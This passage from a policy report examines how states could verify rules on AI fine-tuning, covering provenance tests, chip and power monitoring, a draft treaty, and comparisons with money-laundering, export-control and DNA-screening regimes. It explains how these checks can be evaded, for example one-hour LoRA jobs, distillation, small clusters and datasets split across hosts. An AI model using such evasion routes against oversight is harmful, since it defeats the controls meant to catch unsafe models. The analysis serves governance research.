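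Inspection also comes too late to stop a release. If a state finds that a published model breaks the rules, it can prove the violation publicly, but people will already have copies. The threat of exposure may deter a company that cares about its reputation or a government that values the agreement, but it will not deter an anonymous person who uploads stolen weights. A government that wanted a model to spread could also release it and claim that someone had stolen and uploaded the weights.

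The argument also doesn't cover what people do with a model after downloading it. Loke and Casper acknowledge that people can alter an open model on their own or rented hardware, and that the channels through which models spread are often impossible to monitor. Compliance with a release threshold is easy to verify for open weights because they are published openly. But open weights are among the hardest cases for a rule on later modification, because private fine-tuning may leave nothing for a foreign researcher to inspect.

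### Tracing a tuned model to its parent

Some altered models become known because someone publishes them or sells access to them. Provenance testing can then help establish which model each one came from.

The most reliable tests of whether one model was fine-tuned from another need the weights of both. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order, so swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's behavior. Two models trained from different random weights will generally have similar units in different positions, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measure how well the positions agree.

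The researchers tried this on 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The test worked even on a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, about 250,000 times as many as the one-hour job uses. Someone could defeat it by shuffling the units, so the researchers designed a second test that realigns them first. It still detected related models after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch.

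Neither test detects distillation, because the new model starts from random weights, and Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent. Distillation would be an obvious way around a treaty that restricted models derived from a dangerous one.

When a suspect model is available only through a service, testers have to compare its answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give random prompts to the suspect, its alleged parent and unrelated models. They then check whether the suspect predicts the same next token as its alleged parent more often than it matches the unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90% of the derived models.

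*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by using multiple-choice questions on which the parent model reliably picks a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom pick. A suspect model that picks the same wrong answers is probably related to the parent. With false alarms held to 1%, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs among 770 pairs of models. In a further 1,260 pairs, which covered various ways of deploying a model, it detected 93.5%.

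Those error rates assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, which a state that suspects another of cheating should not take for granted. The risk of a false match also rises with the number of possible parent models tested. If a tester compares one suspect with 100 unrelated models, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about a 63% chance of at least one false match, assuming independent errors. A match obtained through a service is therefore a better reason to demand the weights than to make an accusation.

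Provenance tests could still help investigators trace a model used by criminals to its parent and warn the parent's developer. Regulators could also use them to check whether a supposedly new model was a tuned version of a restricted one. But the tests do not show whether the fine-tuning was legal, and they cannot be run on a model that its owner keeps private.

### How compute monitoring works

Because a state cannot directly prove that nobody on its territory has secretly fine-tuned a model, compute monitoring is based on the idea that it can try to prove its chips were busy doing something else.

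Shavit's design has three parts. The first tracks the chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can record each one when it leaves the factory and follow it to its owner. The second is a log. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into the chip saves a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and stores a hash of them. The owner must keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

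In the third part, inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the hashes. The owner then has to produce a record of the training that produced the saved weights, and the inspectors rerun parts of that training to check that the record is genuine. They can then learn how much compute a run used and what data went into it. Shavit wants the checks to work without disclosing the owner's data or weights, a problem that is still partly unsolved.

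Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month if the owner had 100,000 chips. The last row applies his logging rate to the one-hour fine-tuning job.

| Size of the run in FLOP | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
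| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁸ (the one-hour job) | Inspecting every chip would still miss more than 99% of jobs |

The one-hour job defeats the system before the inspectors arrive. If a chip saves its memory 0.1 times a day on average, the probability that it does so during a 53-minute job is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 53/1,440) ≈ 0.4%

Splitting the job across several chips does not change this, because the total chip-time stays the same. Each chip would have to pause and log its memory about every 23 minutes, more than 600 times as often as Shavit proposed, to give a 90% chance of saving at least one copy during the job. Most of what a chip saved from a LoRA job would still be the frozen original weights, which would also be in memory if the chip were running the model to answer questions.

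Shavit acknowledges that his system does not cover fine-tuning and that fine-tuning can cause serious harm. He rejects extending the system to personal computers because governments would have to watch what citizens do on their own machines.

### Why more layers do not catch small jobs

The schemes proposed in 2025 and 2026 add more kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. One uses security features inside the chips. A second uses external taps that record the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

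These layers were designed for thousands of chips running for months. A thousand chips running for two months could do the one-hour fine-tuning job about 1.6 million times. Small violations can also fall within measurement error. If sensors could account for 99% of the work of a 1,000-chip cluster, the remaining 1% would equal the work of ten chips, enough for about 270 such jobs a day. Whistleblowers are also less likely, since one loyal employee can run a fine-tuning job alone.

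Newer techniques have similar limits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among a data centre's declared work, because training repeats the same cycle of operations and so uses power in a regular pattern. The method catches most long runs within a day, but the one-hour job would finish well before then.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, to help show that the cluster ran no undeclared work. This might work better than a power meter for monitoring a known fine-tuning host, because even a short job needs training data. It would not cover clusters that inspectors don't know about.

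Clusters used for secret fine-tuning can be very small, and some projects might need only one chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In one set of tests, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed every site below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Open-source researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

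Tracking spending does not help much either, because the one-hour job costs only about $3 at the rental price assumed earlier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and procurement intelligence is well suited to finding a secret project to develop a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, but it estimates that such a project would cost about $441 million.

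Verification looks more feasible for closed models, because fine-tuning a model requires its weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might eventually use chip features and network taps to verify that every copy of a model stays encrypted and that only chips with the same protections can read it. States could then look for leaked weights instead of unexplained computing, though this would not work for models whose weights are already public.

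### Post-training in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with an explicit rule on fine-tuning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines post-training as any training after a model's pre-training. The definition would also cover all further training of models that existed before the treaty, including every open-weight model now available.

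The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and requires monitoring and approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Below that, people may train models without telling anyone. Neither the one-hour job nor the long reinforcement run described earlier would need approval, since the approval threshold is about 8,000 times the compute used by the first and more than 100 times that used by the second.

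The drafters chose these limits deliberately. They accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but think large modifications can be prevented. The limits are reasonable because the drafters mainly fear models more capable than today's. They would be wrong for a treaty about emergent misalignment or the removal of safeguards, because both take so little computing.

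Verification is intrusive for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Before a run starts, the state must report all the training code and data to an international body and give that body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The international body may ask for copies of the model during training and may order a pause. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that is open to continuous monitoring. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

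Extending this to ordinary fine-tuning would take a large staff. If a host ran 100,000 jobs a year and each took an inspector one hour to review, each country would need about 50 full-time inspectors for that host alone. The limits on private hardware would also have to be much lower. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s supports its limit of 10²² FLOP because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach it. The same cluster could run the one-hour fine-tuning job more than 400 times a day. To make that job take a week, the hardware limit would have to be about one 200th of an H100, far less than an ordinary gaming graphics card.

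### Readiness and intrusion

Even for large-scale computing, the technology is not ready for an agreement between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty are speculative or still need research, and that the mechanisms available now would be of limited use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing models in use. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but none is adequate if a highly capable state runs the model and wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that can withstand covert attacks by capable states.

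The table uses Ansari's four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), requiring research (five to ten years) and speculative. The ratings themselves are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Claim | Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts check their customers | Applications under false identities | Deployable now, but cannot expose a government that creates false companies | Low, if the agreement permits them |
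| Hosts check their customers | Random audits of customer files | Deployable now, with the same weakness | High, because inspectors see names and business details |
| Hosts run the agreed tests | Repetition by a foreign institute | Deployable now on hosted models | Moderate, or high if the institute needs the training data |
| Hosts run the agreed tests | Secure enclaves | Near-term for cooperative hosts; requires research against a hostile state | Low for data, moderate if inspectors must examine chips |
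| Hosts run the agreed tests | Cryptographic proofs of sampled answers | Near-term for small models; requires research for the largest | Low |
| Developers publish no weights above the threshold | Testing of published weights | Deployable now for capability; cannot establish training compute | None |
| A published or hosted model does not come from a restricted one | Provenance testing | Deployable now with weights; near-term through a service, if nobody evades it | None for public weights, low for hosted models |
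| Nobody tunes closed models in secret | Encrypted weights tied to monitored chips | Requires research | High for developers and data centres |
| Nobody tunes downloaded models in secret | Monitoring of all capable chips, including home computers | Speculative | Extreme |

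## What comparable international controls achieved

Governments have long tried to control other things that are easy to hide or copy, although they cannot watch everyone who handles them. Three of these efforts roughly correspond to the three fine-tuning rules. Banks check their customers to prevent money laundering, companies need licences to export certain hacking tools, and DNA manufacturers screen orders before shipping.

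### Customer checks against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international standard for checking bank customers. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, at first to deal with drug money. Ferwerda (2018) notes in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that almost every country now has a system based on FATF's 40 recommendations. The recommendations don't have the force of a treaty. Each government puts them into its own law, and officials from other countries then evaluate the result. Rietbroek (2022) describes these evaluations as mutual peer reviews. FATF (2026) puts its network at more than 200 jurisdictions. China has been a full member since 2007, so American and Chinese officials have worked within the same system for almost 20 years.

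A country that does badly may be put on FATF's public *grey list* (2026) of countries that have promised to fix particular weaknesses by agreed dates and that accept closer monitoring until they do. Foreign banks tend to treat customers from a listed country as risky, which makes payments slower and borrowing more expensive, so governments work hard to get off the list. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left it in October 2025, and Algeria and Namibia in June 2026.

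This pressure has been very effective at changing laws but much less effective at changing practice. The share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). On beneficial ownership, Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that about 52% of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9% met the test of whether those laws worked.

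The 9% figure matters for fine-tuning because the KYC designs described earlier rely on government registers to confirm what customers say about themselves. If few countries can reliably identify who owns their companies, even a careful fine-tuning host will be unable to do so.

Estimates suggest that anti-money laundering controls stop very little criminal money. Ronald Pol, a legal scholar, concluded in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. Ledger Insights cites a slightly higher interception rate of about 0.2%, based on United Nations statistics for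 2009.

Pol warns that the data are poorly validated, and seizures are a poor measure of deterrence. A gang that keeps its profits in cash because a bank would ask questions is worse off, even though nobody has seized any money. But the unseen deterrence would have to be enormous for the system to be effective despite these figures. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, assessed the system using several methods and also found it expensive and apparently far from effective.

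FATF has responded by grading results more heavily. FATF (2025) reports the first two evaluations under the new approach, of Belgium and Malaysia. An agreement on fine-tuning could grade results from the start, rather than spend its first decades mainly checking whether countries have passed the required laws. It would also have far fewer companies to supervise, since only a few dozen sell hosted fine-tuning. But its controls would be easier to evade, because a criminal can avoid fine-tuning hosts by downloading a model that is only several months behind the leading ones. Avoiding banks means using cash, which is bulky and hard to send abroad.

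### Export controls on things that are easy to copy

The United States learned in the 1990s how hard it is to license the export of software. It classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to find one, using about 250 idle workstations. People abroad could already get Pretty Good Privacy, a much stronger encryption program that an American programmer had given away in 1991. Its supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it as a book. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

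The experience with encryption controls suggests that weights would be hard to control once they are public. It is weaker evidence against a release threshold, because a good programmer could write strong encryption at home, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model. A threshold would apply to those companies before they release weights that others can copy.

A later control on hacking tools shows another problem, the difficulty of defining what a rule covers. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (42 at the end of 2017, according to SIPRI) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export should need a licence. The arrangement is not a treaty organisation, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* points out, and each member applies the lists through its own law. In 2013, after scandals over repressive governments obtaining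 European surveillance technology, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the lists. They wanted to hinder companies like FinFisher and HackingTeam, which sold spyware to governments.

The wording defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract data or change how a program runs. It controlled the systems and technology used to create, deliver or command such software, but not the software itself. This limit was meant to spare ordinary researchers. But people who look for security flaws also write programs that defeat protections, and they share the techniques across borders so that companies can fix the flaws. Just Security argued that governments would struggle to write rules that covered a product like FinFisher without also covering vulnerability information and even automatic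 updaters.

Adoption was nonetheless quick in most places. The list takes effect automatically in some countries, and the European Union generally copies it word for word, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). The United States has to write its own rule. When the Commerce Department published a draft in May 2015, it received what Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* calls a deluge of comments, many warning that the rule would discourage legitimate research. The department dropped the draft, and the American delegation returned to renegotiate the text. One of the delegation's members wrote in The Hill that all the other participants had implemented the control by then.

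In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from two of the technology controls. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) explains that these terms cover sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an attack. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* still found the language too broad. The United States issued a rule in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement, with a wide exception for defensive work.

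The control's effect on the spyware trade is hard to judge because each government makes its own licensing decisions. It could not stop sales from countries outside the group, such as China, which has never joined. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists because decisions require consensus.

A rule on fine-tuning could easily repeat the drafting mistake. A control on "software for removing a model's safeguards" would cover the popular removal tools, but also Hossain and colleagues' experiments and any worst-case fine-tuning before release. Safety testers and attackers use the same technique, so a rule can't use it to tell them apart. Drafters would have to include an exemption for testing in the first draft, with the testers' help, and it would probably have to depend on what people do with the altered model afterwards.

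### Screening of DNA orders

Laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it chemically. The company checks the order before shipping the DNA. This check is the closest parallel to testing a tuned model before the customer may use it.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the screening of DNA orders to a series of shocks. In 2002, scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Some companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to get sensible rules before a disaster led to bad ones. They had in mind a 2004 law against making the smallpox virus,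 which defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine. A company could have committed a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

The first consortium relied on volunteers and declined. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper method, in which software would compare orders with a fixed list without review by a human expert. Critics considered it weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies soon dropped it. That November, both helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members' software compares each order with databases of known organisms. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce, because different DNA can encode the same protein. An expert reviews any match to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and the company checks the customer before deciding whether to ship. American guidance followed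 in 2010 and was also voluntary.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that companies with about 80% of the world's capacity voluntarily screen their orders. A test that Esvelt (2024) described to the US Senate shows that this coverage does not guarantee that dangerous orders are stopped. With the FBI's approval, his team used a false name to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The supposed customer had no connection to influenza research, and the delivery address was an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six companies shipped fragments, together enough to make the virus three times over.

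Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test (92%) were among the 36. The figure for other companies was 24 of 25 (96%), so membership made almost no difference. Companies supplied the fragments partly because each saw only its own order and could not know that competitors were supplying the rest. Hosts that let customers download their adapters could face a similar problem. Someone could split a suspicious dataset among several hosts, have each train an adapter on its share, and add the adapters together. Nobody has shown that this would reliably preserve the harm, but a host that inspects only its own job could not rule it out.

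The United States has now made part of the system compulsory. A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send its own test orders rather than rely on companies' word. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

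The US policy on synthetic DNA leaves obvious gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals may still buy from anyone. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports two objections from American biosecurity experts. Esvelt pointed out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that verified software has not approved, but the policy does not cover those already in use.

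Benchtop DNA synthesizers are the equivalent of fine-tuning at home, but they are easier to control. A synthesizer only makes DNA, so its manufacturer can build in a check on what it produces. A similar check is harder to build into a graphics card, which can run many kinds of programs, because fine-tuning looks much like any other calculation. DNA is also easier to screen because a requested sequence can be compared with databases of dangerous pathogens. No such database exists for dangerous fine-tuning datasets, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one that covered data as mundane as bad advice on car maintenance. This difference may shrink as AI tools make it easier to design harmful sequences that don't resemble any on a list.

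Other countries are behind the United States. Britain published screening guidance in 2024, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) confirms that it is voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Cost is not the main obstacle. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. The European Union has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. China has no national requirement, although it has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk.

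Even so, some of the largest Chinese providers have joined the consortium and promise to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes this mostly to access to customers. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of global synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories has to meet American standards. The paper estimates that extending the requirement to the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. This would not require a treaty, and an international technical standard for screening, published in 2024, already gives companies common requirements to certify against.

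### What lets rivals coordinate

| Control | Who supplies the good | Can users supply themselves? | Can anyone recall it? | What started the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering rules | Thousands of banks and other firms | Partly, with cash or informal transfers | Often, by freezing or seizing funds | The G7 countries |
| Encryption export rules | Any competent programmer | Yes | No | The United States |
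| Intrusion software licences | A few spyware vendors, and many researchers with similar tools | Yes, with skill | No | Surveillance scandals, then Britain and France |
| DNA screening | Mostly specialised companies | Partly, with a benchtop machine | No, once someone has built a pathogen | Laboratory demonstrations and a newspaper's test |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A few dozen companies | Yes, if an open model is good enough | Yes, while the host keeps the weights | No comparable shock or sponsor so far |
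| Open-weight release | A few leading developers, several of them Chinese | Yes, after one download | No | No comparable shock or sponsor so far |

Money laundering rules and DNA screening spread furthest among countries that distrust each other, and in both cases staying out was risky. A country that ignored FATF risked losing access to foreign banks, and a DNA company that refused to screen risked losing its American customers. Staying outside Wassenaar carries little such risk. A Chinese spyware vendor loses nothing by doing so, and may even win the orders that European vendors have to refuse.

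Hosted fine-tuning fits this pattern fairly well. A large government could require its agencies, hospitals and contractors to use only hosts that check their customers and test their models, and foreign hosts that wanted the business would comply. The requirement would have to depend on a host's conduct, not its nationality, because otherwise it would become a trade barrier and give foreign hosts no reason to change.

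The same pressure works poorly on open weights, because a developer that gives a model away has no sale to lose. But developers of open models also sell hosted access, and some want foreign customers for it. A government could deny them that market if they published a model above an agreed threshold. The penalty would come after the weights were public, however, and a company with a large home market might accept it.

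It also helps if a control is worth having even when others cheat. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, which makes sense only if both sides do it, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. Arms control is usually contingent, while DNA screening is mostly demonstrated, because a country that screens orders makes an attack using DNA from its own suppliers less likely, whatever its rivals do. Customer checks and post-tuning tests are similar, because they would protect each government's own public from fraud and faulty medical advice. A release threshold is largely contingent, since a country that held back a model would lose users and be no safer if a company elsewhere published an equivalent one.

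Companies' attitudes matter too. Large DNA manufacturers have supported mandatory screening because competitors that skip the checks can undercut them. Security researchers and software companies fought the Wassenaar control, which the United States took eight years to adopt. A fine-tuning host that already screens its customers has the same reason to support mandatory screening as the DNA manufacturers, whereas a release threshold would meet opposition like that in the open letter of July 2026.

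Membership figures are not good evidence that any of these regimes works. Three-quarters of countries had satisfactory money laundering laws when only 9% could effectively find out who owned their companies. Four-fifths of DNA synthesis capacity was nominally screened, yet 36 of 38 companies shipped pieces of a pandemic virus. One research team exposed the DNA screening problem by ordering under a false name, surely for a tiny fraction of what a national inspectorate would cost. Rivals could let each other make such test purchases without revealing any secrets, and they could start before agreeing on anything else.

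The slow pace of these controls is a more serious problem for AI. The *Guardian* received its piece of smallpox DNA in 2006, and the first compulsory American screening policy with real penalties will take full effect 21 years later. Twenty-three years after FATF was founded, barely a third of countries had adequate laws. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in hacking within months, so if AI controls took as long as either regime, dozens of generations of models would be public before the controls worked.

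## What states have said and done about fine-tuning risks

No group like the G7 has sponsored rules on fine-tuning, and no shock has prompted them, as shocks did for DNA screening. Governments have said a lot about the dangers of AI, and the United States and China resumed talks about them in 2026, but hardly any of this concerns how a small training job can change a model.

### The risks that governments name

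Officials who warn about AI may be worried about terrorists using a downloaded model, a system escaping human control, a rival copying a company's technology, or losing a commercial race. Emergent misalignment is a different problem because an honest customer can cause it by fine-tuning a model on a bad dataset. These worries call for different rules, so it matters which ones a government has in mind.

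The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has unusually broad official backing. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. The report is therefore better evidence of what experts have told governments than of what governments believe. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights the report's point that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

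*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly treats open models as a proliferation problem, in which malicious groups obtain them faster than policymakers can respond.

In July 2024, the Biden administration pointed out that people can download an open model and modify it without its developer's knowledge or control. It recommended no restrictions, and the United States still had none two years later, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

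China's concern has grown more visibly. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing worry about loss of control and about open models in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. In September 2026, the country's AI regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

The European Commission has addressed fine-tuning most explicitly, but its guidelines leave almost all of it unregulated. Britain has mainly contributed measurements from UK AISI's tests of open-weight models.

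| Concern | What governments have done about it | Rule it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | The US named it as the aim of talks with China | Release threshold, and customer checks on hosted services |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | The US and China have both called for human control | Testing before release |
| Copying of American models | The US announced measures against Chinese developers | Customer checks |
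| Commercial and strategic competition | Both countries promote their own open models | None; it is a reason to resist a release threshold |
| Accidental damage from narrow fine-tuning | Apparently no dedicated measure | Post-tuning evaluation |

Concern about copying could make customer checks, one of the three rules, easier to adopt in the United States but harder to agree on with China. In April 2026 the White House announced measures to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice it calls "adversarial distillation" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)). Distillation leaves the American model unchanged, so it is not a fine-tuning attack on that model. But either kind of abuse could begin with an account opened under a false name, and an identity check would help against both. American companies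 therefore have a commercial reason to accept customer checks. China would have good reason to regard a system built to exclude its laboratories as part of the technology contest.

### The US-Chinese talks

The United States and China had last held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. By American accounts, the talks went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said that Beijing had used the talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States (Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026)). Later in 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

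Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering regular talks on AI. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the subjects would include unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, which was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart. Neither government had confirmed the agenda when Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote about it in The Wire China after the summit.

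Two of these subjects come close to fine-tuning, since emergent misalignment is unexpected behaviour and a group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is misusing an open-source tool. But the talks seem to have been prompted by Anthropic's announcement on April 7 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee argues that this announcement drove at least part of the interest in an AI agreement. She writes that China at first suspected hype or a pretext for denying it access, then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. A model could cause that worry without being fine-tuned.

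At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Taken literally, this aim would require a release threshold, because no protocol can keep a published model away from anyone. China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, probably did not understand the aim that way.

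Xi's return visit to Washington, from September 24 to 26, produced more specific commitments. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and that he did not want to open American AI to a competitor (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

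The incident channel's usefulness for fine-tuning risks depends on its definitions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who wanted to know whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. If a gang in a third country tuned a Chinese open-weight model to write malware and attacked an American hospital with it, China might have to report the attack because a Chinese company published the base model, or the United States might because the victim is there. Neither government may know at first which model the gang used. Provenance tests could identify the base model if investigators recovered the weights, but the channel would still only report the attack after it happened, and it doesn't oblige anyone to test a model beforehand.

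Bessent made a more promising remark on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists comparing their methods would probably soon discuss worst-case fine-tuning. But they would only be exchanging techniques, and either government could ignore them.

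Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Three summits have produced a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel and an intention to compare tests. The announced terms include no commitment to check fine-tuning customers, evaluate tuned models or limit the release of weights.

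### China's interest in open models

In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026)). The second of his four main points was about risk awareness and control, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites both passages in disagreeing with the many observers who took Xi's remarks as an unconditional endorsement of open source. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

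Openness has clear benefits for China. Foreign companies build Chinese models into their daily work and may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups that publish good models attract investors and talent, and they don't need enough chips to serve every user themselves. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) finds that government support has played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models but may not continue.

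The Chinese government could stop a model's release. Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because China already identifies and monitors people online thoroughly. He thinks a major cyberattack or proof that a model had helped someone design a pathogen could change their minds. Even then, they might only require developers to filter training data or strengthen safeguards.

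Some Chinese experts also told Webster that it helps China if its best models trail American ones by about six months, because American companies will probably discover new dangers first and Beijing will have time to react. This is plausible for dangers that come with greater ability, but less so for damage from fine-tuning. The experiments found large differences between models trained on the same data, so an American model's response to fine-tuning would not reliably predict a Chinese model's.

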